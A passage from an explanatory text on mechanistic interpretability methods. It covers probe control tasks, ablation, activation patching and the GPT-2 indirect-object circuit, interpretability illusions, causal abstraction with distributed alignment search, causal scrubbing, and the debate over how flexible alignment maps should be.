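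However, a high control score can come from the model's activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes a model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task is due only to the probe. This seems right, because the control labels depend on the word, so activations that preserve the word's identity make the labels easier to learn.

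A control task also rules out only the shortcut it was built to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

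### When do activations represent something?

A selective probe still only shows that information is present. Harding gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** they carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** they can be wrong about the property.

A probe can establish only the first.

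Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to change the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT accepts the sentence. To test whether BERT uses part-of-speech information, the researcher makes that information harder to read from the activations and checks whether BERT does worse on sentences it used to classify correctly.

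Both tests need to leave other information intact, because damage to it could also explain the result. Researchers can check this by training probes for other properties and confirming that the probes' predictions barely change. The output also has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts. If a model favours "is" over "are" after a singular subject, removing information about grammatical number should make the two words about equally likely. A switch from "is" to "was" might also lower the score, but it would not show that the model uses grammatical number.

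*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone does not explain a system's failures. Experimenters can mostly ignore this dispute, because if changing only the part of speech fixes BERT's mistake, that is good evidence about what caused the mistake under any definition of representation.

### Removing information

Ablation removes a component's contribution, and the result depends on what replaces it. Zero ablation sets the component's output to 0, but 0 may be an unusual value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of reference inputs. This removes information that varies between those inputs and keeps what they share.

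The average may also be a value that the component never produces. If a component outputs +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its mean could be around 0. Resampled ablation avoids this by inserting the component's output on another randomly chosen input, but that output carries information about the other input. In this example, it would match the original noun's number about half the time, so researchers need to average results over many draws.

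Removing a whole component may also remove information about other properties. Millière and Buckner describe a more precise method called iterative nullspace projection. Researchers train a linear probe for, say, grammatical number and remove the part of the activations that the probe uses. They then repeat the process with new probes trained on what is left, because several directions may carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether the information is necessary.

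The same technique can insert false information. In an experiment on BERT, researchers changed the activations at a missing verb to indicate that it was either inside or outside a relative clause. They then checked how well BERT matched the verb to its subject. If BERT uses clause boundaries for this, a false signal should cause more errors and a correct one fewer. General damage to the network would not explain a drop in errors.

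### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from a run on another input. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Researchers run the model on the France prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Germany prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

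The prompt with the answer of interest is often called clean and the other corrupted. Researchers usually measure the effect by the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin", and express it as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Recovery can also be below 0 or above 1.

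If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, each may have a recovery of 1, so a recovery of 0.75 doesn't mean that a component contributes 75 percent of the answer. A patch can also recover part of the gap without changing the answer. For example, a patch that moves the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 recovers a quarter of the gap, but "Berlin" still has the higher logit.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by inserting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The two directions can give different results.

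| How two components produce the answer | Restore one in the corrupted run | Disrupt one in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer returns | Answer stays |
| Both are necessary | Answer doesn't return | Answer disappears |

Researchers who patch in only one direction could therefore miss a component that matters. The choice of prompts also affects which components they find. Both prompts above ask for a capital city, so patching between them won't reveal the components that recognise the question as one about capitals.

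A component can affect the output directly or by changing what later components do. Path patching separates these effects by changing a component's output only along chosen routes, such as the route to one later attention head, while everything else receives the original value. Researchers can use it to trace a behaviour backwards, from the output to the components that directly affect it and then to the components that affect those.

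### A worked example: the indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, picks the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. This comparison ignores all other words, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) checks for the expected next token and reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent.

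The researchers hypothesized that the model finds the names, rules out any that appears twice and outputs the remaining one. For comparison, they used sentences with the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These sentences have no right answer because no name is repeated. The researchers took both their patches and their averages for mean ablation from such sentences. Tracing backwards from the output, they found 26 attention heads of seven types.

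| Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | Record that the previous word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | The second "John" | Signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | Copy the name they attend to into the prediction |
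| Negative name movers | The last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

Further tests supported these roles. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending to a given name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they disrupted the signal from the four S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

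The researchers also found that this signal steers the name movers away from the position where "John" first appeared more than from the name itself. When they patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with ones indicating a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The model therefore rules out the repeated name, as hypothesised, but mainly by its position.

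Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit by ablating every head outside it. The remaining circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Every head in the circuit contributed, though occasionally only about 1 percent. They also tested whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, ablating the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect. This held for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

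The first of these checks is weak on its own. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit. But when the researchers ablated the same heads from the circuit and the model, the smaller circuit matched the model less closely than the 26-head circuit did.

Ablation can make a head look less important than it is, because other heads may take over its job. When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, backup name movers took over, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The researchers picked out the eight backups with the largest effect. They suspect that the model learned this redundancy because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

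Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a new kind of mistake. If the model rules out repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John's gift, so that both names appeared twice. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the prediction could still have failed.

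The explanation covers only attention heads. Ablating any single MLP after the first had little effect, but ablating them all together stopped the model from doing the task. The scores also need statistical tests to show whether the circuit does better than alternatives.

The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI systems that search for mechanisms automatically. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main parts from memory, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

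### Steering and patching a direction

Researchers can also intervene on a single direction in the activations rather than on a whole head or layer. In steering, they add a vector *v* to the activations *h* with some strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

One way to find *v* is to average the activations for each of two kinds of input, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects, and subtract one average from the other. Steering can show that adding *v* changes the output, but not that the model uses that direction on ordinary text. A large α may also produce activations that no text would.

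Patching a direction stays closer to normal activity, because it takes the strength from another input. If *v* has length 1, patching from input A into input B gives:

*h*′_B = *h*_B + (*v* · *h*_A − *v* · *h*_B) *v*

This method changes only the component along *v*. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used it to compare ways of finding directions, testing the Pythia family of models on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. The strongest way of finding a direction, distributed alignment search, optimises the direction so that patching it produces the desired output. In the largest model tested, patching this direction changed the log odds by 9.95 on average, compared with 3.42 for a direction taken from a linear probe and 0.01 for a random direction.

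But a powerful search may find a way to produce the output even if the model has no mechanism for the task. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted control tasks, which replace the answers with arbitrary ones. For example, they trained a direction to produce "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". Much of the search's apparent advantage came from its flexibility. After they subtracted the effect on such controls, the optimised direction scored 2.48 and the probe's direction 3.79. (Subtraction can raise the probe's score because some of its control effects were negative.)

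### Can a patch create the mechanism it finds?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, raise a more basic problem. Patching a direction might change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and computes:

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

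The output is always *x*, and the signal seems to travel through *h*₃. The value *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The value *h*₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Now suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right output without changing *h*₃, because the difference in *h*₁ between the two runs switches on *h*₂.

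They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, in the residual stream and in an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. That MLP was a suspicious place to find such a direction, because it had played no significant part in the circuit. For each patch, they measured the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. They could not use the recovery formula, because both prompts have the same right answer and the gap between the runs is close to zero.

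| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

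The disconnected part is what later weights cancel out, so it can't affect the output by itself. Removing it weakened the MLP patch by more than two thirds but barely affected the residual-stream patch. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual-stream direction is real. They expect such illusions to be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden activations are disconnected.

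In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, object that the test can reject genuine mechanisms. In the three-value network, patching *h*₃ from 5 into 1 correctly gives 5. But *h*₃ also has a disconnected part, and removing it reduces the result to 1.8, so *h*₃ would count as an illusion too under this test. In their view, activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a direction that includes some of this variation reflects how the network represents information and is not an illusion.

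They also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak, arguing that a patch that changes the answer only 4.2 percent of the time has failed to locate the information. The logit difference can make such a patch look better than it is. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 percent and a patch lowers this to 50.25 percent, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

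Wu and colleagues are right that the decomposition test is not decisive, but their example does not fully account for the result for the MLP. In their small network, patching all three hidden values transfers the answer, so the layer as a whole carries the signal. In GPT-2 small, patching one direction inside the MLP moved the answer as intended, but patching the whole MLP did not. The MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because the same coincidence would have to occur in many MLPs.

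The two groups disagree less about the data. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results. In their tests, about 70 percent of patches in the residual stream had the predicted effect, compared with about 4 percent in the MLP. Both sets of results suggest that the model uses the position signal in the residual stream and that this MLP contributes little to it.

This exchange suggests several controls. Researchers who patch a direction should also patch the whole component, and be suspicious if only the direction has an effect. They should report how often the answer changes as well as how much the logits change. Removing the disconnected part provides useful evidence, but isn't enough on its own. Testing the residual stream is safer than testing inside an MLP, because information has to pass through the residual stream to reach later layers. *Decomposing Representation Space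 into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also chooses its subspaces to be as independent of one another as possible, rather than to maximise the effect of patching.

Directions found by optimisation also need testing on new examples. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only insert one particular answer. They recommend fitting the direction on many examples and testing it on others, which lets researchers check whether it carries a general variable. Tests of complete algorithms use the same kind of patch, called an interchange intervention, to set such a variable to the value it has on another input.

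Some assumptions will remain untested, and Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state them. For activation patching, they list three: that the chosen components include every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the measure reflects the behaviour of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. They chose the papers by hand, so this is not an estimate for the whole field.

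## How can a complete algorithm be tested against a model's internals?

The patches in GPT-2 small tested one signal at a time, such as the position of the repeated name. A hypothesis about a complete algorithm specifies which intermediate values the model computes and how each one affects the next. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such hypotheses. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts how interventions on the network's internal values change the network's output.

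### From an algorithm to a prediction

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. It might first compute *S* = *x* + *y* and then add *z*, or first compute *T* = *y* + *z* and then add *x*. Both algorithms always give the right total, so the network's answers can't show which one it uses.

Researchers write each hypothesis as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. In the first model, *S* depends on *x* and *y*, and the output depends on *S* and *z*. Researchers then propose a place in the network for each variable. For example, the activations at one token position in layer 5 might hold *S*.

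The test is an interchange intervention, an activation patch from one input, called the source, into another, called the base. The researchers patch the network at the proposed place, and they run the algorithm on the base with the value that *S* has on the source. If the hypothesis is right, the two outputs should agree. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the predictions are:

| Variable transplanted | Value on the source | Number kept from the base | Predicted output |
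|---|---|---|---|
| *S* = *x* + *y* | 4 + 5 = 9 | *z* = 3 | 12 |
| *T* = *y* + *z* | 5 + 7 = 12 | *x* = 1 | 13 |

Without a patch, the network outputs 6 on the base input and 16 on the source input. An output of 12 therefore can't come from a patch that does nothing or from one that carries over the whole source input.

An output of 13 would still be consistent with two algorithms, because a network that first computes *x* + *z* would get 11 from the source and add 2 from the base, which also makes 13. The source (4, 6, 9) distinguishes all three algorithms, since the predicted output is 13 for *x* + *y*, 16 for *y* + *z* and 15 for *x* + *z*.

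Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (pairs on which the patched network and the patched algorithm give the same output) / (all pairs tested)

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) interprets an IIA of 1 for every variable as meaning that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm. Researchers can test only some of these interventions in practice, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reflects this by defining agreement over a particular dataset of input pairs. The choice of pairs also affects what a score means. If the answer is always yes or no, a patch that does nothing may agree with the algorithm about half the time, so the most informative pairs are those where the algorithm predicts that the patch will change the answer.

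A low IIA is evidence against the claim that the chosen place holds *S*, but the network may compute *S* somewhere else. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong matches may miss real causal structure.

A high IIA can also occur when the network has not yet added *x* and *y*. If a place holds the two numbers separately, transplanting its contents gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, just as transplanting their sum would. To check for this, researchers can look for a smaller part that carries *x* alone. Transplanting that part would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If the network has kept only the sum, no such part should exist.

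### Learning where a variable is

The simplest way to match an algorithm to a network is to assign each variable its own group of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) demonstrates this in a small hand-wired network. The network receives two pairs of items and checks whether the pairs either both match or both differ, a task psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. For the first pair, *a* and *b*, one neuron computes max(0, *a* − *b*) and another computes max(0, *b* − *a*). The two neurons have equal values only when *a* and *b* are the same, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair matches".

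Training rarely produces such a tidy arrangement. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, earlier work could not match the variables to groups of neurons but could match them after rotating the activations. A rotation describes the same vector using different axes, just as a location can be given by distances north-east and north-west instead of north and east. A value spread over many neurons may then lie along a single axis. The function that converts activations into this new description is called an alignment map (the name is unrelated to aligning AI with human values).

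Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching in a transformed set of axes. If φ is the alignment map and the variable occupies the first *k* coordinates, the patched activations are:

*h*_new = φ⁻¹(first *k* coordinates of φ(*h*_source), remaining coordinates of φ(*h*_base))

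When *k* is 1, this is the single-direction patch that Arora and colleagues used. The remaining coordinates hold other variables and any activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

The search begins with an arbitrary rotation. Researchers apply the patch to many training pairs and compare the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. They then adjust the rotation to reduce the loss:

loss = −Σ log *p*(algorithm's predicted output | base input, patch)

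The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Finally, the researchers measure IIA on pairs they did not use in the search. In the original method, they also have to choose *k*, the number of coordinates for the variable, by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, replaces this step with a learned mask that sets this number.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), found perfect matches for two variables, one recording whether two items were equal and the other whether one word entailed another, as "poodle" entails "dog". But the entailment variable split into parts that carried the identities of the individual words, so the network may have stored the two words there and worked out the relation later. The equality variable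 did not split this way, so the evidence that the network computed it is stronger.

If DAS finds nothing, that is evidence against the variable lying along a few directions at the chosen place, but the network might still compute the variable and encode it differently. For example, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right, but a search using rotations failed to find a variable that records whether to carry a one.

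### Resampling what should not matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is based on the idea that any hypothesis about a network's mechanism implies that some activations are interchangeable. It tests whether the output stays the same when those activations are swapped, whereas interchange interventions test whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one place in the adding network matters only because it holds *S*. On the input (1, 2, 3), researchers should then be able to replace the activations there with those from any input whose first two numbers sum to 3, such as (3, 0, 8), and still get 6. If the place actually holds *T*, the replacement brings in 0 + 8 = 8, and the network outputs 1 + 8 = 9. Activations that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can come from a random input. The method makes all the permitted replacements at once and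 repeats this over many inputs. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present this method as a way to evaluate claims about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

One common score is the fraction of the model's loss that survives the replacements:

loss recovered = (*L*_random − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_random − *L*_model)

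Here *L*_model is the model's normal loss, *L*_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and *L*_random is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. A score of 1 means the replacements did not raise the average loss. Redwood Research applied the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that classifies sequences of parentheses.

Causal scrubbing can refute a hypothesis that leaves out something the model uses, but it is much worse at detecting one that includes too much. The claim that every activation matters permits no replacements, so it gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing. Similarly, the claim that a location in the network holds *x* and *y* separately permits only replacements with the same *x* and *y*, so it passes even if the network uses only their sum. An average score can also hide the effects of replacements that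 help on some inputs and hurt on others.

### How a model tracks what characters know

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) uses causal abstraction to study theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think. In its stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one character believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character has no belief about it. Here, Bob believes the bottle contains beer but has no belief about the cup, so the right answer about Bob and the cup is "unknown". Some stories also say who can see whom. If Bob can see Carla, the right answer becomes "coffee".

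The researchers needed new stories because changing one detail of an existing test often made the rest incoherent. Their dataset, CausalToM, combines 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents, which can each be changed independently. They tested 15 models, and only three scored above 80 percent both with and without the sentences about visibility. The table shows these three and a smaller model for comparison.

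| Model | Without visibility sentences | With visibility sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The main experiments examined Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. For stories without visibility sentences, Prakash and colleagues proposed the following algorithm:

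1. Number the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are each number 1, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each number 2.
2. At each drink, store the numbers of its character and container alongside the drink's own number.
3. When the question arrives, find the numbers of the character and container it mentions. For Carla and the cup, these are 2 and 2.
4. Find the drink stored with the same two numbers and retrieve its number, which is 2.
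5. Use that number to retrieve the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. In each, the model keeps one copy of a label next to some information and another copy at a later token. An attention head at the later token can match the two copies and fetch the information. This arrangement is useful when the story comes before the question, because the model can label the facts first and retrieve the relevant one later.

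More simply, the model might carry the word "coffee" straight to the end of the prompt without retrieving a number first. To distinguish the two possibilities, the researchers used a second story in which Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is the first drink instead of the second drink, coffee, as in the original story. They copied the activations at the last token of the new prompt into the original run. If those activations hold the drink itself, the model should answer "tea". If they hold the number 1, the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is not the answer to either prompt.

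Patches in layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and patches after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test cases. The model therefore seems to represent the drink by its number first and replace the number with the word between layers 52 and 56. This is strong evidence for the fifth step, because a mechanism that only moved words around would not be expected to produce "beer".

Other patches tested the earlier steps, again with 80 cases each.

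| What the researchers patched | Answer the algorithm predicts | Where the model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Both drinks, using a story with the two sentences swapped | The other drink | Strongest in layers 33–38 |
| The characters and containers, with the drinks' activations held fixed | The other drink | Layers 20–34 |

In the first of these experiments, the activations for "beer" came from "beer" in the other story, and those for "coffee" came from "coffee", so only the information about the words' order and links could redirect the answer. In the second, the drinks had to be held fixed. Otherwise, the patch should change both the labels stored at the drinks and the labels that the question looks up, so they would still match and the answer would stay the same. As the algorithm predicts, the patch did not reliably switch the answer when the drinks were not held fixed.

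They also looked for smaller sets of directions that carry each variable. They trained a mask to select the relevant ones from the main axes along which activations vary, so their alignment map could not change the axes themselves. For the last-token experiments, patching only the selected directions gave the same results as patching the whole residual stream.

For sentences about who can see whom, Prakash and colleagues proposed an additional step in which the model creates a label for the sentence, then uses it to look up what the observed character did. They patched activations from a story where the character could see the other into one where the character could not. Patching the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between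 these ranges, but patching both places worked from layer 10 onwards. This fits the proposal, since replacing only one of two matching labels would break the match. The researchers could not determine exactly what the model retrieves. Blocking attention to earlier sentences gave results suggesting that the retrieved information includes the observed character's number, but they describe this as speculation.

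The same patches gave similar results on the other two models. In BigToM, an existing dataset that includes false beliefs, the drink's number and the word appeared in similar layers to before, but the directions that carried the information were significantly different. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment on BigToM. Qwen used the same mechanism when there were three characters, three containers and three drinks but no visibility sentences. None of the three models consistently solved this larger version when it included visibility sentences.

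The study is better evidence about how the models keep track of facts than about whether they understand other minds. In CausalToM, the right answer is always the container's real contents or "unknown", so no character holds a false belief. The classic tests of theory of mind in children use false beliefs because a child who only reports the facts will answer incorrectly. The prompt also explains when a character has a belief, so the model doesn't have to work this out. And without visibility sentences, a model can answer "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" by finding what Carla put in the cup. Researchers could use the same stories to ask what Carla believes the cup contains and what she put in it, then see whether the mechanisms differ.

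Visibility sentences require the model to work out what one character learns from another's actions, but Prakash and colleagues understand this part of the algorithm least. They ran the patches only on questions the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. They also caution that their findings are not evidence of conscious reasoning or sentience.

### When the alignment map does the work

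A flexible alignment map can make a network appear to follow steps that it never takes. Suppose the adding network computes the total, *t* = *x* + *y* + *z*, in one step, without forming *S* or *T*. One layer holds *t*, which later layers use for the answer, and leftover copies of *x* and *z*, which later layers ignore.

A researcher could still choose an alignment map that defines *S* as *t* − *z*, which is 16 − 7 = 9 on the source (4, 5, 7). If we transplant the 9, keep *z* = 3 from the base and reverse the map, the new total is 9 + 3 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. Another map could define *T* as *t* − *x*, which is 16 − 4 = 12 on the source. If we transplant the 12 and keep *x* = 1 from the base, the new total is 12 + 1 = 13, as the rival algorithm predicts. The same layer therefore passes the test for both algorithms. Both maps are linear, and reversing them performs the addition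 that seems to confirm each hypothesis.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If an alignment map can be any invertible function, researchers can match any algorithm for a task perfectly to any network, given five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs:** the possible inputs could be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
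- **No lost information:** different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs:** in every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room:** the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- **Success at the task:** the network gives the right answers.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, the map can calculate any variable in the algorithm from them. The map can also convert a transplanted value into activations that produce the predicted answer, since every output can be produced by some set of activations. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, while the network only supplies information about the input and turns the resulting activations into an output.

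Both assumptions are reasonable but not certain. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost surely lose no information, if we ignore numerical rounding. In theory, some networks cannot produce every output in their vocabulary, though language models seem able to in practice.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from data. To test whether one can be learned, the researchers used invertible neural networks as maps. One experiment used sentences like those in the indirect-object task and an algorithm with a single intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The researchers could match the algorithm even to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, and they got a perfect match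 with untrained models of every size.

The 410-million-weight model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer map, its IIA was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the first step. Linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained. An untrained model has no mechanism for identifying the indirect object, so the eight-layer map must have learned to do the task itself.

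Results for comparing two pairs were less extreme. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 percent on untrained networks. But no map did better than about 50 percent for an algorithm that first copies one of the four items. Further experiments suggested that the networks contained the information but the map was too small to use it.

These results do not invalidate every use of causal abstraction. Prakash and colleagues found most of their layer ranges by transplanting whole activation vectors, without a learned map that could perform the task itself. When the map is learned, a high IIA is weak evidence unless we know how flexible the map was. Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes that could memorise arbitrary labels.

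### Would restricting the map be enough?

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Some evidence supports this choice. In the Pythia experiment, the linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's own performance, whereas the complex map's accuracy was high from the start. Geiger and colleagues listed many studies that found variables with linear methods, and wrote that no one had yet found a non-linearly encoded variable in a pretrained large language model. Restrictions could also come from outside the network, such as from linguistic theory.

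But these studies mostly searched for linear encodings, so they would have missed non-linear ones, which researchers have found in small networks trained to repeat sequences. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear assumption in the Pythia case but say they cannot formally justify it. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

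*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find mechanisms that don't exist. The researchers tested the absurd hypothesis that a model makes a verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". Pythia-1B does not do this, but it distinguishes men from women, and another direction in its activations affects whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can connect the two, so that transplanting the subject's gender changes the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

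The map they used was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, since it also stretched and skewed two of the rotated coordinates. Ordinary rotations had some effect but did not consistently match the hypothesis. The researchers also prove that rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. In the adding network, for example, a rotation that patches one direction would not give exactly 12, but it would come very close if the layer stored *z* on a much larger scale than the total.

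Parasite features resemble the illusions that Makelov and colleagues described, in which a patch activates a normally dormant pathway. But the model may use both directions in a parasite feature for other purposes, so checking for disconnected directions would not always reveal the problem.

### Testing the algorithm on new inputs

Another reply is to require the match to hold on inputs unlike those used to find it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complex map had low IIA on the test sentences. The map had learned something about particular names instead of a general rule for identifying the recipient.

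Geiger and colleagues accept the proof that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to a network. They even grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map shows how to control the network's output. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we have not observed, and we have little reason to expect a contrived map to do so.

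Huang and colleagues experimented with tasks such as deciding whether a price falls between two limits. The prices might be in Canadian dollars in one version and Turkish lira in another. Checking whether the model represented the algorithm's variables on a new version helped predict whether it would answer correctly, including on versions where other methods could fail. This is a stronger test than measuring interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on more examples of the same kind, because it connects the proposed mechanism to how the model behaves without interventions.

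An algorithm should match the network's ordinary answers before anyone tests its intermediate variables. This check easily exposes the parasite feature for gender. The hypothesis predicts that the model will prefer "are" after "The woman next to the counter", but a competent model prefers "is". Testing on new examples of the same kind would not expose the feature, which already worked on sentences the researchers had set aside.

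This check doesn't help when the algorithm gives the right answers. *Parasite Features* gives the example of carrying a one in Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible algorithm adds the units, checks whether to carry, and adds the tens. For 27 + 64, transplanting "no carry" from another sum should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably produce this change, but the slightly more flexible map could.

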